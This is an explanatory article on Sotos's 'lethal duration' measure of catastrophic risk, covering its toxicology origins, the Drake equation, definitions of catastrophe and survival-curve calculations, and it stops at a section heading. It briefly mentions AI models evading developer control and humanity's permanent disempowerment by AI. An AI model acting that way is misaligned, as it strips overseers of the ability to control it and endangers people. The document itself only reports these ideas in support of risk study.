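# LD50, LD05 and LD01 for catastrophic technologies: measuring the time available for defence

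## From lethal dose to lethal duration

A lethal duration is the number of years until the accumulated chance of a catastrophe reaches a chosen level. LD50 is the time until that chance reaches 50%, and LD05 and LD01 are the times until it reaches 5% and 1%. John Sotos, an American physician, introduced the measure in a 2017 preprint and published the final version in an astrobiology journal as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). Until now, only a small number of people have had the means to end civilization. Sotos worried that biotechnology might give thousands or millions of people that power, and he wanted to know how long a civilization could expect to last if it did. He also proposed comparing LD01 with the time it takes to build a defence.

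The abbreviation LD50 comes from toxicology, where it means the dose of a poison that kills half of a group of test animals. Sotos kept the abbreviation but made it stand for "lethal duration" instead of "lethal dose".

### The dose that kills half

The older LD50 dates from 1927, when Trevan's *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* showed that the share of animals a poison kills rises gradually with the dose. Pharmacologists of the time reported a poison's strength as its "minimal lethal dose". Trevan objected to the term because it implies that one dose kills nearly every animal and a slightly smaller dose kills none. He injected cocaine into mice and recorded how many died at each dose, measured in milligrams per 20 grams of body weight. None of 20 mice died at 0.3 mg, about 55% died at 0.5 mg, 78% at 0.6 mg, 84% at 0.7 mg, and all 20 at 0.8 mg.

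On a graph, such results form a rising S-shaped line called the dose-response curve. Trevan drew curves for four poisons and found that the dose that killed every animal was roughly 4 to 20 times the dose that killed only an occasional animal. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different "minimal" doses for the same drug without either making a mistake.

The curve slopes because mice differ in their individual lethal dose, the smallest amount that would kill them. The height of the curve at any dose shows how many mice have an individual lethal dose at or below it. Trevan wanted a figure for the average animal and considered three kinds of average. For cocaine, the mean individual lethal dose was 0.515 mg, the median (the value that divides the animals into two equal groups) was 0.490 mg, and the mode (the most common value) was 0.439 mg. He granted that the mean was the best choice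 in theory. In practice, for most poisons, the median differed from it by less than the error of a small experiment and was much easier to find. An experimenter only had to try doses around the middle of the curve until they bracketed the one that killed half the animals, rather than map the whole curve. Trevan proposed the name "median lethal dose" and the symbol LD50, with LD25, LD75 and so on for other points on the curve.

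Death was a convenient endpoint because an animal either dies or does not. *What does LD50 mean?*, a guide from Canada's occupational health centre, adds that counting deaths allows comparison between chemicals that poison the body in very different ways. The guide also lists LD01, the dose that kills 1% of the test animals. Toxicologists report LD01 and LD99 much less often than LD50 because the estimate's error is small near the middle of the curve and grows without limit towards the ends.

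The LD50 is only one point on the curve of deaths against dose, so it leaves the rest of the curve unknown. Two poisons can have the same LD50 even if one begins to kill at far smaller doses. Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, therefore object to classifying chemicals by their LD50. They point out that the full curve, which was Trevan's actual subject, carries more information than the one number most people took from his work.

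### Years in place of doses

Sotos's curve also rises from left to right, but its horizontal axis shows years instead of milligrams, and its vertical axis shows the probability that civilization has ended by that year instead of the share of animals killed. From here on, "LD" means lethal duration.

An LD50 of 700 years means that there is an even chance that civilization will end within 700 years. It does not mean that half of humanity will die in that time, as the toxicological use of the term might suggest. If the event happens, civilization ends for everyone. The figure also does not single out the 700th year as the dangerous one, since the event could happen next year or not for several thousand years.

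| | Lethal dose | Lethal duration |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Amount of poison | Years elapsed |
| Vertical axis | Share of animals killed | Probability that civilization has ended |
| Meaning of LD50 | The dose that kills half the animals | The time by which the end is as likely as not to have come |
| Why the curve slopes | Animals differ in tolerance | The event comes at a random time |
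| Where the number comes from | Trials on many animals | A calculation about one civilization |

The analogy holds up fairly well for reading graphs. Both curves rise, and on both one picks a percentage and reads off the corresponding dose or duration. In both cases the outcome is yes-or-no, and a smaller LD50 means more danger. Lethal duration also resembles a method that Trevan mentions for finding an individual lethal dose, in which the experimenter slowly infuses a drug into an animal until it dies and notes the total. A civilization accumulates years in much the same way, except that no experimenter can stop the process.

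Trevan also noticed that a median dose depends on the animals as well as the drug. The dose of insulin that caused convulsions in half of his mice rose by more than a third between two series of tests because the mice had become less susceptible. A lethal duration likewise depends on both the technology and the society that holds it.

The two curves slope for different reasons. The dose-response curve slopes because mice differ in tolerance. If they all had exactly the same tolerance, the curve would be a vertical line at the dose that kills them all. Sotos's curve slopes because chance determines when somebody causes the event, so even a thousand identical civilizations would end at different dates. The spread would remain even if every input were known exactly.

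The more serious loss is repeated trials. Trevan could check his theory by using his insulin curve to predict the size of measurement errors, then comparing the prediction with 455 tests on groups of 60 mice. About 453.8 of the tests should have fallen within 37.4% of their batch average, and 454 did. He also calculated how little a small experiment reveals. A dose that kills half the animals in the long run may kill none or all of a group of five. Humanity is a single subject whose trial is still running, and its survival so far is weak evidence about technologies that are only now spreading. Nobody can measure a lethal duration as Trevan measured a lethal dose, so it has to be calculated from other estimates.

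### Actors, chances and survival

The calculation tracks the cumulative probability of a lethal event, which for Sotos was the end of technical civilization. An actor, which Sotos calls an "entity", is any person, group, state or machine able to cause that event. E is the number of actors, and P is each actor's probability of causing the event in a given year, by intent or accident.

E and P together give the hazard rate, the yearly rate at which the event occurs if it has not already happened. When P is small, the hazard rate is about E times P. A thousand actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the event in a year, produce a hazard rate of about one in a thousand a year. The survival probability is the chance that the event has not happened after a given number of years. It starts at 100% and falls over time, and the LD50 is the number of years it takes to fall to 50%. At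 a constant hazard rate of one in a thousand a year, the LD50 is just under 700 years, using a formula that a later section derives.

Sotos describes the two inputs as measures of how lethal a civilization's biotechnology is to its population and of its "psychosociology", which concerns how people behave. Lethality can rise quickly as tools become cheaper and skills spread, and there is no obvious reason for behaviour to change at the same rate. Sotos quantified the biotechnology input using PubMed, a database of biomedical publications. The resulting median survival time for human civilization was decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for human behaviour.

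In the simplest version, the hazard is constant, so the LD05 and LD01 can be calculated from the LD50. The complaint that Sadasivan and colleagues make about lethal doses applies only when the hazard changes over time, because two technologies could then have the same LD50 but pose very different levels of danger in the first decade.

### The lifetime term in the Drake equation

This kind of measure came out of astrobiology, which had long lacked such a number for the Drake equation. The equation estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy are sending out signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, and the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then signalling technology arise. The last term, L, is the average time a civilization keeps communicating. The estimate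 is directly proportional to L, so if civilizations last 300 years rather than 3 million, the galaxy holds one ten-thousandth as many of them at any moment.

L also bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy is old and vast yet shows no sign of anybody else. If technological societies destroy themselves soon after they arise, that would explain the silence. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of proposed solutions, places this idea among the "catastrophic" ones. The classic version, probably more popular during the Cold War, blamed nuclear war. The review adds the misuse of biotechnology and predicts that nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and geoengineering will join the list. Estimating L requires a rate, which a list of possible causes does not provide.

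Sotos's model supplies one. In it, L is less than 1/(E × P), so the thousand actors in the earlier example would put L below a thousand years. Sotos also calculated that, in a large set of civilizations with the same median survival time, only one in 10<sup>24</sup> would remain after 80 times that period. Half of the remaining civilizations are lost in each period, so 80 periods leave about one in 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. He judged this rate of loss compatible with the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilizations that spread among the stars. The result depends on the large assumption that civilizations everywhere develop advanced biotechnology before they become vigorous colonizers of other star systems.

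The astrobiological setting in a sense restores the many test subjects that the analogy with toxicology had lost. Across a galaxy of civilizations, the LD50 would be the time by which half of them had ended, which is very close to what Trevan meant by a median. Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan, in work summarized by the University of Rochester, take a similar view of the human case. They focus on the average lifetime of species with energy-intensive technology and suggest that humanity's present situation may be a generic consequence of certain evolutionary pathways. However, nobody has observed any of the other civilizations, so the comparison helps interpret an LD50 but does not test it.

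There may also be no paradox to explain. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) describes an argument by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses for the terms of the Drake equation. Several of those terms are so uncertain that using realistic ranges leaves a substantial chance that there are no other civilizations to detect, even if the average number is high. If they are right, our failure to detect any is weak evidence that civilizations are short-lived. This removes one reason for finding a short L plausible, but it does not affect the calculation for Earth, which uses estimates of E and P for humans alone.

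### Cooper's argument

Joshua Cooper, a mathematician at the University of South Carolina, had already linked biotechnology to the Fermi paradox. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) argued that any community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry. He argued that it then destroys itself when some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

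A hypothetical example shows why such an end could still be slow. Suppose 10 billion people are alive, the population grows by 2% a year, and each person has a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent. Suppose also that each release immediately kills half the people alive at the time.

At the start, there are about 1,000 releases a year, and 34 successive halvings would reduce 10 billion people to fewer than one. But the attackers die too, so releases become rarer as the population shrinks. Growth and killing balance at around 300,000 people. At that size, a release happens about once every 35 years, which is also how long a population growing by 2% a year takes to double. Humanity could stay near that level for thousands of years, and only an unlucky run of releases in quick succession would cause extinction.

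E therefore falls as people die in this example, whereas in the simplest form of Sotos's model it stays fixed until the event. The time measured also depends on which event is chosen. Cooper wrote about a pathogen that kills everyone, while Sotos wrote about the end of technical civilization. In the example, the population drops from 10 billion to about 10 million in roughly a year. Technical civilization would hardly survive that, so the time to its collapse would be about one year, but the time to extinction could be thousands of years.

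## Deciding which event counts as lethal

A lethal duration depends on which event counts as lethal, so the calculation starts by defining that event. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos treats a civilization as dead once it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, but he notes that extinction or some other endpoint would also work. He requires only that the endpoint stay the same throughout, that the actors act independently, and that the calculation stop the first time somebody triggers the technology.

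### Thresholds in use

Sotos chose loss of communication because he was estimating the lifetime term in the Drake equation. This is an odd definition of catastrophe, because a world that kept its people and farms but lost the industry behind its radio transmitters would count as dead, as would humanity for nearly all of its past. Lemarchand (2010), in *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia*, a survey of the search for extraterrestrial signals, observed that humanity became detectable from other stars at about the time it became able to destroy itself. A return to the technology of 1900 would therefore count as lethal under Sotos's definition, although well over a billion people were alive then.

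Cooper's threshold is close to the other extreme. He counted a simulated population as extinct when fewer than 4,000 people remained, which in a world of 8 billion means losing 99.99995% of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is stricter and reserves "extinction" for the disappearance of all living humans. The paper also counts irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophes. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose any meaningful influence and the means of regaining it. This might kill nobody, so a death count alone cannot measure how severe these outcomes are.

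Forecasters need an event that someone can check later. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the 170 participants as half subject experts and half "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-term questions. It also quotes a question with a lower threshold, about whether a genetically engineered pathogen would cause the death of more than 1% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period.

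The question needs to name a cause of death, because between 3% and 4% of the people alive today will die of ordinary causes within five years, which already exceeds a 1% threshold. The time limit also affects which events count. A disease that killed 1% of humanity every year for 30 years would kill about a quarter of the population without ever killing 10% within a five-year period.

Scholars do not agree on a number either. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that the Global Challenges Foundation also defines a global catastrophe as the death of 10% of the population, while Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. At today's population, the first death threshold is about 80 times the second.

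Legislators have chosen far smaller events. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

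New York also began with a higher threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The legislature has since repealed that text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which adopts California's term and its threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

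These thresholds are low because both states use "catastrophic risk" to decide what large developers must assess, publish and report. New York's original law also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that prohibition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). An incident that killed 51 people would not end the process that Sotos models. Governments would investigate it and change the rules, so E and P would probably be different afterwards. A lethal duration for such an event therefore measures only the time until the first one.

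| Used by | Event | Deaths needed in a world of 8 billion | Losses that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos | Civilization can no longer communicate between stars | No fixed number | Those from the first use of the technology |
| Cooper | Fewer than 4,000 people remain | All but 4,000 | Those from all attacks together |
| Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 800 million | Those within five years |
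| California and New York | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Possibly none | Those from a single incident |

The last column can change the answer as much as the number of deaths can. Six attacks in five years, each killing 2% of humanity, would together pass the tournament's threshold, although none would alone.

### The share of the population killed

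The most literal way to adapt the LD50 from toxicology would be to choose a share of humanity (1%, 5% or 50%) and ask how long it will be until an event kills at least that share.

The share killed and the accumulated probability are separate choices, so a table can list one lethal duration for each combination of the two. The hazard rates below are invented and constant over time.

| Share of humanity killed | Hazard rate | LD01 | LD05 | LD50 |
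|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 1 in 500 a year | 5 years | 26 years | 350 years |
| At least 5% | 1 in 2,000 a year | 20 years | 100 years | 1,400 years |
| At least 50% | 1 in 20,000 a year | 200 years | 1,000 years | 14,000 years |

In this example, there is a 1% chance that within 200 years some event will kill at least half of humanity, and a 50% chance within 14,000 years. The durations never get shorter going down a column, because any event that kills half of humanity also kills at least 5% and at least 1%.

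Raising the death toll that counts as lethal lengthens the durations more for some technologies than for others. In the table, an event that kills half of humanity is 40 times rarer than one that kills at least 1%. In Cooper's example, the share killed averages one half, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If those shares follow a bell curve, nearly every release kills at least 1% and about half kill at least 50%, so the durations for losing half of humanity would be about twice as long as those for losing 1%. People would get little warning from smaller disasters with such a technology.

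Even a well-known event can be hard to assign to a row. ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and estimates of the death toll range from 17.4 million to 100 million. The pandemic barely reaches the 1% threshold on the lowest estimates and reaches 5% on the highest.

### Deaths per hour

Lemarchand reports a more direct measure of destructive power, the "lethality coefficient". This is the largest number of victims a weapon can cause in an hour, given its rate of fire, number of targets, range, accuracy, reliability and other factors. According to Lemarchand, the coefficient of available weapons grew by a factor of 60 million over 100 years. He also expresses this as 600,000 a year, which is 60 million divided by 100. Since he describes the growth as exponential, a doubling time is more useful, and his figures imply one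 of just under four years.

The coefficient does not account for who will use a weapon or when. A weapon in a guarded store has the same coefficient as an identical one on open sale, but the one on sale adds far more to the hazard rate. The coefficient can help with E, because it indicates whether a weapon is powerful enough for its owner to count as an actor. Even for that purpose, an hour is a poor unit for anything that spreads, such as the 1918 influenza, which killed hardly anyone in its first hour.

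To estimate timing, Lemarchand had to use different data on deaths in wars over the past 500 years and in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. Deadlier events are rarer, in a regular pattern called a power law. He extended the pattern and found that an event that kills everyone is possible within the next few hundred years. This approach could in principle supply a hazard rate for every row of the table above. However, the largest event in his data, the Second World War, killed tens of millions of people, so the estimate depends on the pattern continuing to events about a hundred times larger.

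### When an attempt can fail

Sotos assumed that the technology "never fails to end civilization once triggered". He excluded some failures by counting only actors who have the "full stack", his term for the ability to obtain the weapon and deliver it in sufficient quantity. But these actors can still fail, because a device may malfunction or health authorities may contain an outbreak before it spreads widely.

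One way to repair the assumption is to add q, the probability that triggering the technology causes the lethal event. P then becomes the probability that an actor triggers the technology in a given year, and the hazard rate becomes EPq. Sotos's model is the case in which q is 1.

In the earlier example of a thousand actors, the hazard rate was one in a thousand a year. If q is 0.1, it falls to one in 10,000 a year. The LD50 rises from just under 700 years to just under 7,000, and the LD01 from about 10 years to about 100.

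Attempts still happen as often as before, but nine out of ten fail. The first attempt therefore has a 90% chance of being a failure that people survive and can learn from. They might restrict access to the technology, which would lower E. The failure might also inspire imitators, which would raise P. Sotos explicitly leaves out the effects of near misses, and adding a constant q does not account for them.

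The value of q also depends on the chosen event, since an attack is more likely to kill at least 1% of humanity than at least half of it. The three hazard rates in the invented table could all come from the same series of attempts. If somebody triggered the technology at a rate of one in 100 a year, q would be 0.2 for killing at least 1% of humanity, 0.05 for at least 5% and 0.005 for at least 50%. Changing the threshold then only requires changing q, as long as E counts the same actors throughout.

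A q of 0.1 is also ambiguous. It could mean that each attempt has its own one-in-ten chance of success, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that the technology works at all, in which case either every attempt would succeed or every attempt would fail. In the second case, the accumulated probability can never rise above 10%, however many attempts people make. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attempt each year, the LD01 would hardly change, at about 105 years instead of 100, but the LD05 would be about 690 years instead of 510, and there would be no LD50.

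### Collapse and recovery

q is hardest to estimate for the end of technical civilization, because it is unclear how much damage that would take. Sotos argued that a civilization-ending technology "need not be highly lethal". A densely populated world may depend on critical infrastructure and industrial processes with little slack. Disrupting them could cause enough social chaos to end a technical civilization even if most of its people survived the attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar scenario from Gopal and colleagues, in which one or more pandemics lead to collapse by disrupting food, water, power and law enforcement.

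The opposing view is that societies recover from very large losses. The 1918 pandemic did not bring down industrial civilization. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the 14th century, yet European states and trade survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that because people live in so many different environments, extinction would require virtually everyone to die and the few survivors to be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. He considers it unlikely that even a nuclear war would cause extinction directly, although one study he cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people.

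This is good evidence against quick extinction but much weaker evidence against collapse. Koch and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Indigenous peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states fell, partly because of conquest. Medieval Europe is also an imperfect guide, because most of its people lived close to the land that fed them, while modern cities depend on distant suppliers. Modern societies also have medicine and scientific knowledge that medieval ones lacked, so it is unclear which kind of society would cope better. The 1918 pandemic suggests that an industrial civilization can survive losing up to 5% of its population, but none has yet faced a worldwide loss of 30% or 50%.

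The two sides may also mean different things by the end of a civilization. Sotos's calculation stops when a civilization first stops transmitting, so one that resumed 200 years later would still count as dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a collapse as existential only if it is irreversible, which nobody could know for certain at the time. If half of all collapses were permanent, the hazard rate for permanent collapse would be half the rate for all collapses, and at a constant rate every lethal duration would be twice as long. But a temporary collapse should still count when we compare LD01 with the time needed to build a defence, because it would shut down the laboratories and factories building it.

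## Calculating LD50, LD05 and LD01

Once the lethal event is chosen, a lethal duration depends only on the number of actors, E, and each actor's yearly chance of causing the event, P. The simplest model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* keeps E and P constant and uses the same P for every actor. Multiplying P by q throughout accounts for attempts that fail.

### The survival curve

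Take one actor and one year. The actor causes the event with probability P, so civilization survives the year with probability 1 − P. With two independent actors, it has to survive both of them, and the probability is (1 − P) × (1 − P). With E actors it is (1 − P)<sup>E</sup>. Surviving y years means getting through such a year y times in a row, so the survival probability is

C(y) = (1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup>

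The exponent, Ey, is a number of actor-years. A hundred actors over 100 years carry the same total risk as 10,000 actors over one year, because both amount to 10,000 actor-years.

Sotos considers 10,000 actors, each with a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The probability of surviving the first year is 0.9999999 raised to the power of 10,000, or about 99.9%. It falls to 99.0% after 10 years, 90.5% after 100 years and 36.8% after 1,000 years.

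The exponent is needed because each year's 0.1% risk applies only if civilization has survived until then. Adding up the yearly risks instead would make catastrophe certain after 1,000 years. The error is negligible over a decade, because civilization has almost certainly survived the earlier years, but it becomes large over centuries.

### Solving for the number of years

LD50 is the value of y at which C(y) equals 0.5. Because y is in the exponent, solving for it requires natural logarithms, written ln. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives ln 0.5 = Ey ln(1 − P), and dividing by E ln(1 − P) leaves y on its own. The same steps work for any accumulated chance x, written as a fraction (0.5, 0.05 or 0.01):

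LDx = ln(1 − x) / (E ln(1 − P))

Both logarithms are negative, so the answer is a positive number of years. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, and the three durations become:

- LD50 ≈ 0.693 / (EP)
- LD05 ≈ 0.0513 / (EP)
- LD01 ≈ 0.01005 / (EP)

With 10,000 actors, EP is 0.001 a year, so the LD50 is 693 years, the LD05 is 51 years and the LD01 is 10 years. Simple division is good enough for the LD01, since 1% divided by 0.1% a year is 10 years. The same method gives an LD50 of 500 years, which is almost 200 years too short.

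E and P appear in the approximate formulas only as a product, and each duration is inversely proportional to that product. Halving the number of actors therefore doubles every duration, as does halving each actor's chance of causing the event. If the true value of either E or P is ten times the estimate, all three durations are a tenth as long as calculated.

LD50 is always about 13.5 times LD05 and 69 times LD01, whatever the technology, because E and P cancel out when one duration is divided by another. Within this model, a lower percentile therefore adds no information about the danger, although there may be other reasons to plan around it.

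*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) applies the formula to several groups, using a higher P of one in a million. It gives only the LD50 for each group, but the LD05 and LD01 follow from the fixed ratios.

| Actors (E) | Chance per actor per year (P) | Hazard rate (EP) | LD50 | LD05 | LD01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 a year | 693 years | 51 years | 10 years |
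| 3,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.003 a year | 231 years | 17 years | 3.4 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 a year | 23 years | 1.7 years | 4 months |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.18 a year | 3.85 years | 3.4 months | 20 days |

Sotos gives 3.8 years for 180,000 actors. He describes the actors in the two middle rows as molecular biologists, and counts only those who know how to collapse civilization. The 180,000 are people who have published genetics papers, a proxy that the next section examines. The durations under a year also rest on the assumption that an actor is equally likely to cause the event at any time of year.

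In the last row, a hazard rate of 0.18 gives a 16.5% chance of the event within a year. The chance is slightly lower than the rate because the rate covers the whole year, including any time after the event has happened. At a hazard rate of 0.001, the two figures are practically identical.

The formula can also give the largest P that allows a chosen duration. An LD01 of at least 20 years requires a hazard rate of no more than about 0.0005 a year. Each actor could then have at most a one-in-20-million chance per year if there were 10,000 actors, or about one in 360 million if there were 180,000.

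### The median and the mean

LD50 is the median lifetime in a large set of identical civilizations. The mean lifetime is longer, at about 1/(EP), which is 1,000 years for the 10,000 actors, because a small number of very long-lived civilizations raise it. Only 37% would reach 1,000 years, but about 5% would last for 3,000 years or more.

At a constant hazard, the mean is about 1.44 times the median, so mistaking the mean for the median overstates a civilization's durability by about 44%, and the reverse mistake understates it by about 31%. The term L in the Drake equation is a mean, so it should be estimated with 1/(EP) instead of the LD50. The exact mean is very slightly below 1/(EP), because −ln(1 − P) is slightly larger than P, which is consistent with Sotos's use of 1/(EP) as an upper limit on L.

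The most likely single year for the event is the first, with a probability of 0.1%. The probability that it happens in the 693rd year is about half that, because there is an even chance that it will already have happened by then.

With a constant hazard, past survival also neither raises nor lowers future risk. If civilization survives for 693 years and E and P are still the same, its LD50 is another 693 years.

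### Actors with different chances

Actors are unlikely to share the same P. Sotos deals with known differences by sorting actors into groups. If E<sub>1</sub> actors each have a yearly chance P<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> actors have P<sub>2</sub>, and so on, civilization has to survive every group in every year:

C(y) = [(1 − P<sub>1</sub>)<sup>E<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − P<sub>2</sub>)<sup>E<sub>2</sub></sup> × …]<sup>y</sup>

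Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If every P is small, the result is

LD50 ≈ 0.693 / (E<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub> + …)

The hazard rate of a mixed population is therefore the sum of its members' rates. Suppose ten actors who each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year join the original 10,000. They add 0.001 a year, as much as the original actors combined, so the LD50 drops from 693 years to 347.

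Sotos prefers to convert the unusual actors into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. An actor whose P is twice the normal value counts as two actors. Three actors, each with six times the normal P, count as 18, which adds 15 to E. The original formula then applies.

Hazard rates from different technologies add up in the same way. Sotos infers that the technology with the most actors dominates the total if P is the same for everyone. He estimates that two people could trigger a global nuclear catastrophe. If they had the same one-in-a-million annual P as each of 30,000 molecular biologists, they would add almost nothing to the total, but at 1.5% per year each, they would add as much as all the biologists combined. Counting actors cannot rule out such a difference in P, so the inference depends on the assumption that P is equal.

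Adding up the values of P works as long as each one is small. At P = 0.1, approximating ln(1 − P) as −P is off by about 5%, and Sotos advises against using the approximation for any actor with P above 0.1. In one of his own examples, he gives each of the 2,755 people and families who had at least $1 billion in 2021 a P of one in a million per year, which makes the LD50 251 years. If one of them instead had a P of 15%, which is above his limit, the LD50 would be 4.2 years and that actor would account for 98% of the hazard.

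Adding the values of P in this example gives 4.5 years instead of 4.2. This approximation always overestimates the time available, and the error grows quickly at higher values of P. For a single actor with a 50% chance per year, the LD50 is exactly one year, but the approximation gives almost 1.4. If an actor is certain to cause the event within the year, the approximation gives about eight months, while the full formula is undefined because zero has no logarithm. Adding −ln(1 − P) for each actor instead of P gives the exact result for any P below 1.

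All this applies to known differences. Uncertainty about which value of P is correct is a separate problem, because it changes the shape of the survival curve.

### When the number of actors grows

A fixed E is hard to defend for a technology that is becoming cheaper and easier to use. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* therefore includes a version in which the number of actors grows exponentially at a rate r while P stays the same. If E is the number of actors at the start, the number after t years is E × e<sup>rt</sup>, where e is about 2.718.

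Actor-years make the effect easy to follow. With 10,000 actors, the accumulated probability reaches 50% after 693 years, or 6.93 million actor-years. Growth does not change that total, since P is the same for everyone. It only means that the actor-years accumulate faster. Over y years, a growing group accumulates E(e<sup>ry</sup> − 1)/r of them, while a constant group accumulates Ey. Setting the growing group's total equal to the constant group's total at its lethal duration, and solving for y, gives

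LD<sub>growing</sub> = ln(1 + r × LD<sub>constant</sub>) / r

For 2% growth, r is 0.02 and the constant LD50 is 693 years, so the expression in brackets is about 14.9. Its natural logarithm is 2.70, and dividing by 0.02 gives 135 years. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Growth rate (r) | LD50 | LD05 | LD01 | LD50 divided by LD01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 693 years | 51 years | 10 years | 69 |
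| 2% | 135 years | 35 years | 9.2 years | 15 |
| 50% | 11.7 years | 6.6 years | 3.6 years | 3.3 |

The growth rate r compounds continuously, so an r of 50% means the number of actors rises by about 65% each year. If the number rose by 50% each year instead, r would be about 40.5%, the LD50 would be 13.9 years and the LD01 would be 4.0 years.

Growth at 2% cuts the LD50 by four-fifths but the LD01 by less than a tenth, because growth takes time to have much effect. It greatly shortens durations much longer than 1/r, where r is the growth rate, but hardly changes those much shorter than 1/r. Since 1/r is 50 years for 2% growth and 2 years for 50% growth, only the faster rate makes much difference to the original LD01 of 10 years.

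When E grows, the ratios are no longer fixed, so LD05 and LD01 can't be calculated from LD50 alone. Suppose two technologies both have an LD50 of 135 years, but one has a constant hazard and the other starts with a much lower hazard that grows by 2% a year. The first has an LD01 of 2 years and a 5% chance of causing the event in the first decade, compared with 9.2 years and 1.1% for the second.

Fast growth also narrows the range of likely dates. With a constant 10,000 actors, there is a 90% chance that the event happens between 51 and about 3,000 years from now, a range too wide to be a useful prediction. With 50% growth, the range is 6.6 to 14.6 years.

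### Limits to growth

That narrow range depends on growth continuing, and Sotos calls growth without limit "nonsensical". There cannot be more human actors than people. Growing from 10,000 actors to 8 billion would take 27 years at a growth rate of 50%, and 680 years at 2%.

The formula has no such limit, so it can give an alarmingly short LD50 for a tiny hazard. Suppose that P is a thousand times smaller than before, at one in 10 billion. With a constant 10,000 actors, the LD50 is 693,000 years. With 50% growth, it is 25.5 years. It is this short only because, in the formula, the number of people with the means to end civilization has by then grown to about 3.5 billion, nearly half of humanity.

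Long durations depend heavily on where growth ends, so they cannot be estimated from the growth rate alone. Suppose that the number of actors grows at 50% until it reaches 100,000, which takes 4.6 years, and then stays there. With the original P of one in 10 million, the LD50 becomes 72 years instead of 11.7, and the LD05 becomes 7.9 years instead of 6.6. The LD01 is still 3.6 years, because it comes before growth stops. With the smaller P of one in 10 billion, the same ceiling raises the LD50 from 25.5 years to about 69,000.

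Cooper's example, in which anyone alive might release a biological agent, is the extreme case. P is the same as for the original 10,000 actors, but E is a million times larger. The median time to the first release is about six hours. E could grow further only if the population grew.

The hazard can also fall if the technology becomes harder to access or people become less likely to misuse it. *Survival Strategies* (2008) studies the general problem of how something, such as data on a hard drive, can last indefinitely. If the chance of surviving each year is constant and below 100%, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so lasting forever is possible only if the yearly odds keep improving.

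The paper considers a schedule in which each year's risk is roughly a fixed fraction, b, of the previous year's risk. The risk over all future time then equals the risk of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. If b is 0.6, for instance, this is two and a half years.

Even a much slower improvement would change the result for the 10,000 actors. If their hazard rate started at 0.001 and fell by 1% a year, b would be 0.99, and the total future risk would equal that of 100 years at today's rate. The accumulated probability would never exceed about 9.5%, so there would be no LD50. The LD05 would rise from 51 years to about 72, but the LD01 would rise only from 10 years to about 10.5, because little of the improvement would have happened by then.

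## Counting the actors who could cause the event

Published counts of E for biotechnology range from two dozen to about 180,000. Every lethal duration is inversely proportional to E, so the LD01 at any given P varies by the same factor of 7,500. E should still be easier to estimate than P, because somebody could in principle count people and organizations, whereas nobody can observe a yearly probability.

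### The full-capability rule

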